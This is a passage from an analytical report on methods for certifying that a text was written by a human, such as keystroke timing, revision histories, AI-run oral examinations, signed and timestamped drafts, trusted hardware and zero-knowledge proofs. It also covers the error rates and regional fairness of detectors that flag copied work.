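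Neither approach necessarily detects a borrowed idea, but a record of the conversation with the model could. *NIRVANA* (2026) describes a writing program with ChatGPT built in. The program stores the student's questions, the model's replies and every keystroke, with timestamps, so a researcher can see when the student asked for help and what they did with the answer. This works much better than inferring help from pauses, provided the student doesn't consult another model on a phone.

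The right definition of "human-written" depends on what the reader needs to know. A science teacher checking whether a student understands an experiment cares who supplied the explanation, so a reworded answer fails even if the student chose every word. A publisher worried about copyright cares mainly about the wording and might accept a novel whose plot began as a model's suggestion. Both need to know which definition a certificate uses before relying on it.

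## Checking revisions and asking the writer questions

A checker can learn little from the timing of key presses about why a writer changed a sentence or whether they understood it. Other methods are to read the revisions, compare pauses with the difficulty of the words, or ask the writer to explain the text. These make copying harder to disguise, because a copyist has to get the content right as well as the typing rhythm. But researchers have tested these methods far less than keystroke timing, and almost never against people trying to fool them.

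### One sentence, two histories

Suppose a finished essay contains the sentence "The grain tax fell hardest on small farms." The table shows two invented histories of that sentence, one from a student who composed it and one from a student who retyped it.

| Step | Composing | Retyping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The tax hurt farmers. | The grian |
| 2 | The tax was unfair to small farms. | The grain tax fell hardets |
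| 3 | The tax fell hardest on small farms. | The grain tax fell hardest on small farms. |
| 4 | The grain tax fell hardest on small farms. | (no change) |

The composer first narrows "farmers" to "small farms", then replaces "unfair" with a claim that evidence could support. Before step 4, they write the next sentence, about a tax on windows, and notice that "the tax" has become ambiguous, so they go back and insert "grain". The copyist also makes two corrections, but both fix typos.

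Condrey suggests comparing the number of changes in meaning with the number of repaired slips, and flagging sessions where the ratio is too low. The composer above made three changes in meaning and repaired no slips, while the copyist repaired two slips and made no changes in meaning. Retyping studies have already found that copyists insert and delete less than people who are composing. This check would also consider the purpose of each change, so the software would need to interpret language. Condrey's own example of a change in meaning, replacing "affect" with "effect", shows how difficult that is, because a copyist could easily type the wrong word and correct it.

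Real writers revise a great deal. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes ten graduate students in computer science who let a browser extension record their work on five research papers over four months. They added about 119,000 words and deleted about 63,000. In 57% of working sessions, they did at least three different kinds of work, such as writing new text, clarifying a sentence and adding a citation. But the share of words deleted varied widely, from 30 for every 100 added on one paper to 68 on another. A tool that expects as much deletion as in the second paper might therefore flag the first.

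Anyone checking revisions also has to guess, in part, why the writer made a change. Zhou, Chen and Chung (2026), in *IRIS*, describe software that infers stages of writing from a keystroke log to help writers explore their own document histories. Inferences that may be wrong are reasonable for that use, but a certificate would need more certainty. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026) points out that a writer may review a passage without changing it. A writer who tries three versions of a sentence in their head and types only the last leaves the same text history as someone copying the sentence.

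To pass a careful revision check, an imitator would have to invent earlier wording and plausible reasons for changing it. Some of those reasons would have to depend on the rest of the essay as it stood at the time, as with the insertion of "grain". Condrey argues that this is harder than forging timing but accepts that a cheat could plant errors and correct them. Condrey says researchers still need recordings of people making fake revisions, so nobody can yet give a pass rate for such a check.

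The order of the changes can expose a cruder kind of cheating, where a student pastes a whole essay and then polishes it. Davalos and Zhang (2026), in *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, simulated 400 such sessions and compared them with the 1,447 real ones in the CoAuthor collection. Their classifier caught nearly all of the simulated sessions and mistook only one real session for wholesale pasting. When the simulated student pasted the text in smaller chunks, the classifier still caught 82.5% of the sessions. They acknowledge that they designed the cheating that their classifier detected, and that retyping at a suitable pace would escape a check based only on timing.

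The results also suggest that revision is a poor way to tell which sentences in a mixed text came from a model. The CoAuthor writers deleted only 7.2% of the characters that GPT-3 supplied and 9.6% of those they typed themselves.

### Drafts and revisions from a language model

A language model can write a clumsier version of a finished sentence, so it could supply the false starts missing from the revision history of someone who copies out a finished text. No published study seems to have measured how often a model's drafts and revisions would pass a revision check, and the most similar experiments had other aims.

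Le and colleagues gave a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, the abstracts of four prize-winning papers and had it revise each one 100 times. At each step, the model chose a kind of writing activity and changed the text accordingly. They compared a version trained on the students' recordings with one that was not. The trained version used an average of 9.75 of the 15 kinds of activity, compared with 6.75 for the untrained one. It also moved between drafting and revising more like people do, while the untrained version tended to stay in one stage.

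But all three human judges preferred the untrained version's text for fluency, coherence and similarity to human writing. The trained version also carried out the activity it had chosen in only about 16 of its 100 steps, compared with 38 for the untrained version. A check that only counted kinds of activity might therefore have rated the trained model as more human, but a teacher who read the revisions would probably have noticed that something was wrong. The model was small and dates from 2024, so its poor writing is weak evidence of what current models could do.

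The researchers also asked GPT-5 to predict what a writer would do next from the text so far, and it did poorly, with an F1 score of 0.41. Producing a believable next step is easier than predicting the one a particular person took, so the low score doesn't show that writing histories are hard to forge. Le and colleagues note that the writer's actual choice was not necessarily the only correct answer.

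Chatbot designers have a different reason to imitate revision, which is to make conversations feel more human. *Beyond Words* (2025) describes chat agents that hesitate and edit their own messages, with changes ranging from a corrected typo to an added sentence. A program can produce the outward signs of revision, but this doesn't show that its changes would make sense as the revision history of an essay.

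*Humanly* (2026) comes closer to a security test. It compared the sessions of human participants with those of an agent running on GPT-5.5 that operated a writing program. However, its detector estimated whether a person or a program was typing, not whether the revisions were plausible, which a check for origin would need to judge.

### Pauses before difficult words

If composers pause to find words, their pauses should be longest before the hardest ones. Condrey (2026), in *Detecting Cognitive Signatures in Typing Behavior for Non-Intrusive Authorship Verification*, turns this idea into a measure called the cognitive load correlation:

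cognitive load correlation = Spearman correlation between c and τ

Here c is a list of difficulty scores, one for each word or similar unit of text, and τ is the list of inter-key intervals just before those units. A score might measure how deeply nested the grammar is at that point, or it might be the word's surprisal, which is higher when the word is less likely to follow the two words before it. The Spearman correlation compares how the two lists rank the units. It is 1 if the longest pause comes before the hardest word, the second longest before the second hardest, and so on. It is near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

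The table applies the measure to five words from the sentence about the grain tax. The difficulty ranks (5 is the hardest) and the pauses are invented.

| Word | Difficulty rank | Pause when composing | Pause when retyping |
|---|---|---|---|
| tax | 2 | 310 ms | 180 ms |
| fell | 4 | 900 ms | 230 ms |
| hardest | 5 | 1,400 ms | 200 ms |
| on | 1 | 150 ms | 210 ms |
| small | 3 | 240 ms | 190 ms |

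When there are no ties, the correlation is:

1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

With five words, the denominator is 120. The composer's pauses have the same ranking as the difficulty scores, except that "tax" and "small" are swapped, so the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 0.9. The copyist's squared differences add up to 16, for a correlation of 0.2. A typist who took twice as long over every word would get the same correlation because the rankings would not change. This is an advantage over a fixed limit on pause length.

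The link is weaker in longer texts. Condrey gives correlations of 0.35 to 0.55 for composing and less than 0.15 for copying. But the figures come from different collections, in which different people typed different texts, so composing may not explain the whole gap. The copying figure draws partly on a collection of 136 million keystrokes from Aalto University, which Condrey describes in the paper on forged typing as free, unconstrained typing. That would make it unsuitable as an example of copying. Condrey accepts that a study in which the same people both compose and copy is still needed.

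*Typing Behavior in Human-LLM Interaction* (Schütz, Cherif and colleagues, 2026) offers some independent support for the general idea. Its 36 participants wrote prompts for a language model to solve easy and hard tasks, and they typed more slowly and paused more on the hard ones. This links typing to the difficulty of a whole task, but not to the difficulty of particular words.

Condrey tested a classifier on attacks, using the typing of 4,971 student writers as honest examples. The attacks were plain copying and pasting, statistical mimicry, "reverse-engineered timing" and "expert adversarial forgery". The classifier's area under the curve was 83% for all four together.

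This result provides little evidence about the cognitive load correlation. Only one of the classifier's seven measures was a stand-in for the correlation, and the two most useful were the unpredictability of the intervals and the tendency of similar intervals to follow one another. Condrey doesn't explain how the forgeries were made or give separate results for them, but does say that the classifier did "substantially" better against copying and pasting alone. The combined figure is a weighted average of the figures for the four attacks, so the classifier must have scored below 83% against at least one of the other three attacks.

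Even 83% would be too low for most universities. If the scores for honest and forged sessions followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that flagged 1% of honest writers would catch only about 16% of forgeries.

Condrey's claim that this kind of evidence resists forgery is therefore supported mostly by argument. An imitator would need pauses that match the difficulty of the particular text, both within words and between clauses, and bursts and revisions consistent with those pauses. Condrey says that typists produce the finest of these patterns automatically and can't produce them deliberately. That is plausible for a person typing by hand. But the difficulty scores come from the text, so a program that forges timing could use the same text to make its delays depend on the words.

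Condrey also cites Mehta and colleagues' results as evidence that the patterns are hard to reproduce deliberately, but none of their participants tried to imitate composing.

A copyist could also memorise the text and rehearse the pauses. Condrey estimates that this would take 30 to 60 minutes for 1,500 words, about as long as writing the essay, and so would remove the incentive to cheat. But nobody has timed it, and many students would need much longer than an hour to write 1,500 good words. A student who doesn't understand the subject might not manage it at all. Condrey suggests comparing several sessions to make rehearsal harder, but *Stability and Contextual Sensitivity of Keystroke Process Features* found that most keystroke measures vary widely even for the same student.

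Some copyists might pass the check without trying to fool it. Condrey acknowledges that the correlation may be higher for people retyping in a second language. Rewording a model's answer could also raise the correlation.

### Asking students about their own work

A teacher can test understanding more directly by asking the writer about the text. Condrey proposes interrupting the writer with requests such as "Summarize your argument so far in one sentence". Someone who had copied without reading closely should answer more slowly and less coherently. Condrey hasn't tested this, and the interruptions could disturb honest writers and change the typing that other checks measure. Oral examinations take place after the work is finished. Two universities have recently published trials in which AI systems conducted them.

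The larger trial took place in an operating systems course at Bar-Ilan University in Israel. Sarne, Sagi and Ben Zion (2026) report in *Explain Your Code* that 247 students took 546 examinations on programs they had submitted. Students could use AI to write the code. In each examination, a language model read the student's program and asked three questions about specific lines, making the next question harder or easier depending on the last answer. Students had 16 minutes in total to type their answers. One student had to explain why a function cleared certain data between runs and what would go wrong if it didn't.

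Other copies of the model did the grading, with one marking the code without seeing the examination and another marking the answers without direct access to the code. On the third exercise, the examination score was almost uncorrelated with the quality of the code (−0.07) but moderately correlated with the student's average grade across the degree (0.42). The course's automatic tests barely distinguished between students, because at least half of each group scored full marks.

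These results suggest that the examination measures something about the student that the code doesn't reveal. But they don't validate it as a test of authorship. A strong student who had a model write the whole program would probably explain it well and have good grades in other courses. Nor did Sarne and colleagues compare the scores with those of human examiners. A student's scores on two exercises had a correlation of only 0.31, so a single examination is a rough measure even of understanding. (Five students appealed against their examination marks, and staff upheld all five appeals.)

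Such examinations are practical for large classes because the models cost an average of at most $1.37 per examination. Sarne and colleagues estimate that human examiners would have spent 146 hours on the questioning alone.

### What a correct answer shows

A student who answers well understands the work at the time of the examination, but they may have gained that understanding by writing it or by studying it after a model wrote it. Sarne and colleagues therefore had their system rate authorship separately, based on whether the student talked about the code "as its author". The rating didn't affect the grade.

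| Exercise | Examinations | Authorship established | Partially established | Not established |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83 | 71 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 162 | 154 | 1 | 7 |
| 3 | 216 | 213 | 0 | 3 |

Nobody knows how many of these ratings were right, since the researchers had no independent record of who wrote each program. In one case, the system found strong signs that a model had written a student's code, with the same pattern repeated across four files and no traces of development. The student explained the code very well, scored 92, and received the rating "authorship established". The explanation was good evidence that the student understood the code, but it did not account for the signs that a model had written it.

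Failing to explain the work doesn't prove copying either. Sarne and colleagues cite research, done before language models were widespread, in which about a third of beginners whose programs passed the automatic tests struggled to explain their code. Writers can also forget why they made a choice, or find it hard to answer under pressure.

Suppose 900 students composed their essays and 100 copied them. If 90% of the composers and 60% of the copyists can answer questions about their essays, 870 students will pass, including 60 copyists. Passing lowers the chance that a student copied, but only from 10% to 7%. Of the 130 students who fail, 40, or 31%, will be copyists. Failing is therefore stronger evidence of copying than passing is of composing, but most of the students who fail will have written their own essays.

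A single score can hide this distinction. *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) describes a program that asks four or five questions about a student's submitted work, then gives a confidence score from 0 to 100 that the student wrote it. The program is a proof of concept that has not been tried on students, so the error rate for a score of 80, for example, is unknown. Testing would also have to include people who had studied an essay written by a language model before answering.

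### Rehearsed answers and live help

To pass an oral examination, an imitator has to reproduce an author's knowledge of the text, or get help from someone who has it. The second trial, at New York University, dealt with both possibilities. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (Ipeirotis and Rizakos, 2026) describes how an AI voice agent examined 36 students in one term and 37 in the next, asking about their final projects and a case from the course. The agent had a summary of each project but couldn't see the submitted work, so it couldn't ask about a particular slide or sentence.

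Ipeirotis and Rizakos argue that students who rehearse answers without understanding them get stuck after one or two follow-up questions, and that a student who can answer anything the examiner asks has learned the material. This is a good defence of the examination as a test of learning, but it wouldn't help a publisher who needs to know who wrote a novel. The researchers didn't test rehearsed students, and they say they haven't established that the grades are valid.

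Predictable questions make rehearsal easier. The first term's agent was instructed to choose one of eight cases at random, but it chose the same case in six of the first seven examinations. In the second term, ordinary code chose the case, and no case came up in more than 22% of examinations.

Examiners can also ask for new work. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes interviews in which students usually can't look at their submitted code, because "clever cheaters" can quickly learn enough from it to answer questions. An instructor may instead ask them to rewrite a small part or solve a simpler problem on the spot. A student who can do this has the skill the assignment was meant to test, but may still have copied the assignment to save time.

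Live help is harder to rule out. The New York students took their examinations at home and recorded themselves, which may deter someone from whispering answers off camera. But Ipeirotis and Rizakos acknowledge that if a fluent student repeated answers an AI gave through an earpiece, neither the transcript nor the video would show it. Bar-Ilan used a dedicated room with a locked-down computer and two cameras, but no invigilator. The instructor watched an average of only five minutes from each hour of recording and found no violations in those samples.

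## Signed records, trusted hardware and private proofs

Writers usually record their writing on their own computers, so a dishonest writer could edit a log before anyone checks it, or send a genuine log with a different text. Cryptography can expose both tricks, which makes it the main way to protect binding. But it protects whatever the recording program received, including false input.

### Sealing three drafts

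Suppose a program saves three drafts of the sentence about the grain tax, each on a different day. It hashes each draft together with the previous draft's code, which links the codes in a chain. The codes below are invented and shortened. A real code from SHA-256, a widely used hash function, has 64 characters.

| Day | Draft | What the program hashes | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | The tax hurt farmers. | Monday's draft | 4f1a |
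| Wednesday | The tax fell hardest on small farms. | 4f1a and Wednesday's draft | 9c27 |
| Friday | The grain tax fell hardest on small farms. | 9c27 and Friday's draft | b63e |

The program sends each code to a time-stamping authority, an outside service that returns a signed statement of the code and the time. The authority doesn't see the text. On Friday, the program itself also signs the last code with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

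A checker can later recalculate the codes from the drafts and compare them with the signed and timestamped ones.

| What happened | Would the checker notice? |
|---|---|
| Someone changed a word in Wednesday's draft | Yes, because the last two codes no longer match |
| Someone removed Wednesday's draft | Yes, because Friday's code depends on it |
| The writer sent a publisher a different final text | Yes, because the text doesn't produce b63e |
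| The writer changed Wednesday's draft, recalculated the codes and signed again | Only from the timestamps, because the new codes didn't exist on Wednesday |
| A model wrote all three drafts on Monday, and the writer saved one each day | No |
| The writer retyped each draft from a phone | No |
| Software entered the drafts with forged timing | No |

A signature doesn't stop a writer from rebuilding the chain, because a writer who holds the private key can sign a revised history as easily as the original. Signatures normally protect an honest signer's message from other people, but here the signer is the suspect. Condrey (2026) calls this "trust inversion" in *Cryptographic Proof of Process (CPoP)*, a draft technical standard. The writer still can't get a new timestamp dated last Wednesday, so timestamps strengthen Illingworth's case for version history against the charge of backdating.

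C2PA, an industry standards body, defines Content Credentials, the best-known standard for signed records. A credential carries signed statements about how an image, video or document came to exist, along with a hash that ties them to the file. C2PA (2025) explains that a credential shows that the statements are intact and that the signer is on a recognised list, but doesn't establish whether the statements are "true". A valid credential can therefore contain a writer's false claim to have composed an essay.

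### Checking that a key was pressed

False input is hard to stop because the writer controls the computer. Condrey (2026), in *A TEE-Based Architecture for Confidential and Dependable Process Attestation in Authorship Verification*, proposes moving the recorder into a trusted execution environment. This is an isolated part of a processor, and even the computer's owner should not be able to change or read the code and keys inside it. The processor can sign a statement of which code is running there, so a checker knows that nobody has replaced the recorder with one that falsifies records.

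The keystrokes still have to reach the recorder from outside. Condrey describes three levels of protection for that route:

| Level | How keystrokes reach the recorder | What a cheat could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Through a protected channel from the writing program | Make the writing program send invented keystrokes |
| Operating system | From the core of the operating system | Tamper with that core |
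| Hardware | Along a secure path that verifies the physical device | Retype a model's text |

Only the hardware level shows that a keystroke came from a physical device, and even that may not be enough, because the malicious USB devices that Lotto and colleagues studied are also physical and register as keyboards. The hardware would need to recognise a particular trusted keyboard. Protecting the signing key isn't enough either, since a secure chip can sign a log of invented keystrokes.

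Condrey offers a proof that a dishonest author has almost no chance of producing accepted evidence without genuine human typing. The proof covers forged signatures, forged hash chains and keys that leak from the processor, but not the simplest attack, sending fake keystrokes through the normal channel. Condrey acknowledges in the paper's limitations that the recorder can't detect fake keystrokes at the software level, so the proof can't hold against them.

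The recorder ran quickly in tests, but they don't show that a writer could use it at home. Condrey ran it on one Intel server processor, where each 30-second checkpoint took 63 milliseconds of processing and the recorder restarted within about 0.2 seconds of a crash. Intel has dropped the feature the recorder needs from its newer desktop processors. Condrey has not yet implemented the example of a hardware-level path, which relies on TrustZone, a different technology from the chip designer ARM.

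The speed also weakens the evidence of how long a session lasted. Each checkpoint includes a calculation whose steps a computer must do in sequence, and Condrey presents the resulting chain as proof of the session's length, with no need for a trusted clock. But a four-hour session has 480 checkpoints, which at 63 milliseconds each take about 30 seconds to compute. Someone who had invented the keystrokes in advance could build a four-hour record in that time. An outside service that noted the start time would catch a record that arrived too early, but the cheat could wait before sending it. The draft standard instead has the calculation run throughout each interval, which would make the chain better evidence of elapsed time but use far more computing power.

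Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (LLNL) in California has invented a system that signs typed text as likely to be human-generated. The writer can attach the signature to the text and stay anonymous, and websites can check it before deciding what to publish or promote. The signature can also record how long the typing took and which program the writer used. For uses that require a known author, LLNL suggests adding a fingerprint scanner.

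When LLNL last gave the system's status, in March 2023, it was at technology readiness level 2, which on the usual nine-level scale means that researchers have worked out a concept but not yet shown that it works. LLNL has filed for a patent, but its description of the system doesn't explain how it would recognise human typing.

Even a perfect version would certify only that a person was present at the keyboard, so a student who retyped an essay from ChatGPT would get a valid signature. LLNL lists detecting cheating on essay assignments among the uses, but the system could detect it only when the student didn't type the essay.

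### What a keystroke log gives away

More detailed records also expose more about the writer. Typing habits can identify people, which is worrying for anyone who writes anonymously. *Active Authentication of Keyboard Users* (2018) reports a test on 736 people that wrongly accepted impostors 0.8% of the time and rejected the right person 1.3% of the time. TypeNet, the neural network that other researchers later adapted to detect copying, was first built to recognise people. *TypeNet* (2020) describes training it on 55 million keystrokes from 68,000 people and testing it on up to 100,000 others. The network can compare new people without retraining, so a company with many writers' logs might be able to link a pseudonymous essay to somebody's coursework.

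How a person types can also reveal signs of their health and mood. Condrey (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Proof of Human Authorship via Zero-Knowledge Process Attestation*, cites research linking these patterns to early Parkinson's disease, stress and emotional state, and argues that keystroke logs fall under the European Union's strict rules for biometric data.

Writers may care more about keeping their abandoned drafts private. A full log contains everything they deleted, including insults, borrowed phrases and bad first paragraphs. The program could share only hashes of the drafts, since nobody can read a draft from its hash. But then a teacher or editor couldn't read the revisions, which are some of the best evidence that the writer composed the text.

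### A proof that hides the typing

Condrey tries to avoid this choice with a zero-knowledge proof, a way to convince someone that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. A person could use one to prove they are over 18 without giving their date of birth. In Condrey's system, the writer's computer keeps the log and produces a proof that the log satisfies certain rules.

| What the writer proves | What stays hidden |
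|---|---|
| At each checkpoint, 12 measures of typing behaviour fall within three standard deviations of the population average | The measurements |
| The checkpoints are in order and at least 25 seconds apart | The exact times |
| Each checkpoint links to the previous one and to the state of the text | The drafts and edits |
| A random sample of the sequential calculations is correct | The intermediate results |

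The checker learns whether the proof is valid, the claimed length of the session and the hash of the final text. The proof doesn't identify the writer, and a checker shouldn't be able to tell whether two proofs came from the same person. A publisher that needs the writer's name must also ask for an ordinary signature.

The system is fast enough, and its proofs are small enough, for practical use. For a one-hour session, Condrey's program took 23.4 seconds to make the proof on a recent Apple computer and about 70 seconds on an older laptop. The paper gives the proof's size as 256 bytes for the whole session in one place and 256 bytes for each of 120 checkpoints in another. Even the larger total, about 30 kilobytes, is smaller than most photographs. Checking the proof takes between 8 milliseconds and one second, depending on which description is right.

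The accuracy figures are much less convincing. Condrey reports that the system classified 96.8% of sessions correctly, compared with 97.1% without the privacy layer. Adding random noise to protect the people whose data went into the population averages reduced accuracy to 94.2%. These results come from simulated sessions, in which the forger picks each measurement at random from the permitted range. A check that accepts everything in that range should accept all of those forgeries, which would put the accuracy near 50%. Condrey doesn't explain what else could have rejected them.

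Condrey does concede that forgers who know the limits would get through the basic version almost every time. A stronger version also looks at whether the measurements fit together and change naturally from one checkpoint to the next. In simulations, it accepted between 67% and 74% of forged checkpoints, depending on the forger's method. Condrey then treats a one-hour session as 96 independent checkpoints, a reduction from 120 because neighbouring ones resemble each other. If a forger has to pass them all, the pass rate is at most:

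0.74⁹⁶ ≈ 3 in 10 trillion

This calculation assumes that passing one checkpoint doesn't make it easier to pass the next, but a forger who finds a method that works can keep using it. The same multiplication also implies that most honest writers would fail. If each of 12 measures has a 99.73% chance of falling within three standard deviations, as Condrey assumes, all 12 will do so at 96.8% of checkpoints, and an honest writer will have only about a 4% chance of passing 96 checkpoints in a row. A usable system would have to allow some failed checkpoints, which would also make it easier for forgers to pass.

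Retyping is a problem for this system too. Condrey sets the normal range for timing from 168,000 people who were copying out sentences, so a copyist's rhythm should look normal. A separate test measures how much the writer revises, and it reportedly flags 4.1% of honest writers and passes 6.3% of copyists. Condrey attributes these figures to ScholaWrite and describes it as a collection from 143 students. Le and colleagues, who made the collection, recorded only ten students, so the source of the figures for copyists is unclear. The test also requires writers to disclose some statistics about their edits, which makes the system slightly less private. And it doesn't solve the problem of mixed writing, because a passage pasted between honest ones can look like a large revision.

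The most important assumption concerns the recording device. Condrey accepts that the author controls it and may lie. The proof shows that the author's computer holds numbers that obey the rules, but a program could have produced them, including the times, instead of a keyboard. Condrey suggests making the proofs inside a trusted execution environment, which would help only if the keystrokes reached it through a secure path.

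No one has yet tried the system on real users. Condrey proposes a study of at least 200 honest writers, followed by attacks from independent testers. Condrey would count it against the design if, for example, the system rejected more than 10% of honest checkpoints or its stronger version accepted more than one in a million forged sessions.

### From the author to the reader

A teacher can check a record when the student hands in the essay, but checking a book is harder. Evan Czaplicki (2026) points out in *Old Books and Verified Text* that an oral examination needs a chain of custody only inside the room, while a book needs one that runs from the author through the publisher to a reader who may live centuries later.

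Czaplicki, who created the programming language Elm, suggests a digital manuscript with a complete log of edits. The author's device would use a private key held in hardware to sign each event in the log, along with the time and codes identifying the device and the author. The editing software might block pasting from other programs. Czaplicki also worries about exposing drafts, because a bad one could be "a lifelong embarassment", and hopes someone will find a way to verify the log without publishing it. Condrey's proofs are an attempt at this, though a weak one so far.

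Czaplicki expects people to forge these logs, so the proposal would also make "Verified Text" a protected designation, with laws against misuse like those against counterfeiting and fraud. Unlike hardware, these laws could deter retyping, because an author who retyped a model's novel and labelled it "Verified Text" would be breaking the law even if the log looked perfect. But someone would still have to prove the retyping, perhaps with messages, the author's account with an AI company, or a witness.

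If a copy-editor corrects one comma, the book's hash changes and the author's record no longer matches the published text. C2PA lets a new credential name an earlier version of the file as its "parent", so a publisher could sign the edited book and link it to the author's manuscript. Readers would then have to trust the publisher's account of what changed. Signing certificates also expire. Adding a trusted timestamp before the certificate expires can extend a credential's life, but a library or archive would have to keep adding new timestamps for a book meant to last for centuries.

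Attaching a credential to plain text is harder than attaching one to a photograph, because there may be no file to hold it. C2PA's specification allows programs to hide the record in invisible characters that survive copying and pasting. According to *c2pa_unstructured_text*, a code library that does this, the specification reserves the method for cases where nothing else is feasible. A 2026 document from the Unicode Consortium, which maintains the standard for encoding characters, says the method breaks that standard's rules. *Content Binding* (2026), a draft internet standard, rejects hidden characters because they look the same as some known attacks, and puts the signed record in a visible block instead. Retyping the text removes either kind of record, so if an AI company attached a credential to a model's essay, a student could get rid of it by copying the words by hand.

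These standards describe what happened to a text, whereas Condrey's CPoP draft is a proposed standard for evidence of how someone wrote it. A program would seal a checkpoint every 30 seconds by default and start a new file after 1,000 checkpoints, or a little over eight hours of writing, so a novelist would produce a long series of linked files. The draft defines four levels of assurance, from keys stored in ordinary software to dedicated, tamper-resistant security chips.

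In the draft, Condrey names retyping as the main attack and writes that it remains "economically viable for short documents", since a longer text takes longer to copy. But length gives a publisher little protection, because a person typing 40 words a minute could retype an 80,000-word novel in about 33 hours, which is little work for a $2 million book deal. Condrey relies on pauses and errors to make copying harder to disguise, so the draft depends on the same behavioural checks as other tools.

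It is also far from becoming a standard. *Proof of Process (PoP)* (Condrey, 2026) was submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force as an individual proposal and expired in August 2026. The renamed version, CPoP, dates from March 2026 and was due to expire in September. LF Decentralized Trust Labs, part of the Linux Foundation, listed the related open-source project as still seeking a sponsor.

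### Proof that an account belongs to a person

Another kind of credential is meant to show that an account holder is a real and unique person without revealing who they are. LF Decentralized Trust's *Decentralized Trust Infrastructure at LF* (2026) describes the First Person Network, which plans to issue these personhood credentials for use across many services. Such credentials could make it harder for one person to run many fake accounts that post reviews or essays.

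A credential showing that an account belongs to one real person doesn't show who composed the texts posted from it. Suppose a website allows one account per person, and a member uses theirs to post 50 essays generated by a language model. The credential is valid each time, because the member is one real person. If the website asked for it again before every post, that would show at most that the member was there to approve each one.

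In the proposal for the open-source version of Condrey's protocol, LF Decentralized Trust Labs similarly says that existing identity systems can verify who performed an action but not whether human thought went into it. Some of the new credentials are meant for software, such as a design described by LF Decentralized Trust that lets an AI agent prove that a person or an organisation controls it. Such an agent could write and publish an essay on its own and still present a valid credential from its owner.

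## Wrong accusations and the review of flagged writers

A teacher holding a flagged essay needs to know how likely the flag is to be right. That depends on how many students copied as well as on the false-flag rate. Suppose a university screens 1,000 essays with a detector as good as Duolingo's best one, which caught 41.41% of copied answers at a 1% false-flag rate.

| Essays that students copied | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are right |
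|---|---|---|---|
| 200 (20%) | 82.8 | 8.0 | 91% |
| 100 (10%) | 41.4 | 9.0 | 82% |
| 20 (2%) | 8.3 | 9.8 | 46% |
| 5 (0.5%) | 2.1 | 10.0 | 17% |

The number of wrong flags hardly changes, but there are fewer copyists to catch in the lower rows. If 2% of students copied, more than half of those flagged would be innocent. The general formula is:

share of flags that are right = p × c ÷ (p × c + (1 − p) × f)

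The share of flags that are right depends on how many essays were copied, how much of the copying the detector catches, and how often it flags essays that weren't copied. If only 2% of essays were copied, the detector would have to flag fewer than 0.2% of the others for 82% of its flags to be right. A threshold that strict would also miss more of the copying.

Repeated screening raises a student's chance of being wrongly flagged. If a student hands in 40 essays during a degree and each has an independent 1% chance of a wrong flag, the chance of at least one is 33%. In practice, the errors probably fall repeatedly on people with unusual typing habits, so fewer students would face an accusation than this figure suggests, but some would face several.

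These calculations also assume that the developer knows the false-flag rate, and measuring it accurately takes a large test. The detector in *Humanly*, which looks for software input, caught 17 of 20 submissions by an AI agent and flagged none of the 17 by people, which the paper reports as a false-flag rate of 0.0%. But a detector that wrongly flags 16% of honest writers would have about one chance in twenty of flagging none of 17 honest submissions.

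### Differences between regions

An average false-flag rate can hide large differences between groups. Niu and colleagues calculated the share of honest test takers that Duolingo's detector did not flag in each of the seven regions that supplied more than 5% of the total. The table shows their figures converted to false-flag rates.

| Region | Share of test takers | False-flag rate |
|---|---|---|
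| Eastern Asia | 13.0% | 2.79% |
| Southern Asia | 25.5% | 1.49% |
| Western Asia | 7.1% | 0.50% |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 6.8% | 0.49% |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 12.9% | 0.32% |
| South-eastern Asia | 6.3% | 0.31% |
| Northern America | 9.6% | 0.23% |

The detector wrongly flagged about 28 of every 1,000 honest test takers in Eastern Asia, twelve times the rate in Northern America, where it flagged about two. Niu and colleagues call the differences small, and the percentages of honest test takers who were not flagged do look close, at 97.21% and 99.77%. Eastern and Southern Asia accounted for 38% of test takers but about five-sixths of the wrong flags in these seven regions.

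The same flag would therefore mean different things in different places. If 2% of test takers copied in both regions, and the detector caught 41.41% of them, only 23% of its flags in Eastern Asia would be right, compared with 79% in Northern America. (The paper doesn't give either rate by region.)

The exact ratio is uncertain. If the analysis used only the test portion of the data, the Northern American rate is based on about six wrong flags, and the true ratio could be from about 5 to 28. Chance is still very unlikely to explain the whole gap.

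The paper doesn't establish what causes the gap. Writing in a second language can't easily explain it alone, because most test takers in Latin America presumably do that too, and the detector rarely flagged them. If proctors missed more copyists in Eastern Asia, some answers counted as honest there would actually be copied, making the region's false-flag rate look too high. Niu and colleagues filtered the answers to reduce this problem but don't explain how. The detector also learned from proctors' past decisions, so it may have picked up any bias in them. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare people with similar keyboards, first languages and levels of English, using answers known to be honest.

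Researchers disagree about whether text detectors are biased against non-native English speakers. Goldbach (2026), in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper*, cites a test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged 61% of 91 essays by such writers. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, replies that the best-known evidence of this bias comes from a small dataset. Hao, who works at ETS, says that later ETS research on a large dataset showed that carefully developed detectors aren't necessarily biased this way. Jiang, who led that research, reports an accuracy close to 100% on essays for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam.

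Those results are for detectors that analyse finished text, so a detector that analyses typing may misjudge different people. ETS has also studied the fairness of keystroke detectors. Hao's chapter cites a 2024 paper on the subject by Jiang, Zhang and colleagues but gives no error rates by group from it.

A gap between groups in wrong flags may also have more to do with how people write than with who they are. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026), a study of text detectors in Russian, suggests that a formal style and a rigid template can make human writing look machine-made. A group that often writes this way would then get more wrong flags. The cause matters to a developer trying to repair the detector, but an honest student is wrongly flagged either way.

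### How proctors handled fake flags

When Duolingo's detector flags an exam, a proctor decides whether to uphold the flag. Belzak and colleagues tested this safeguard by secretly adding fake flags to 170 exams in each of two trials in 2025. The detector had not flagged any of these exams, and proctors had already cleared them all.

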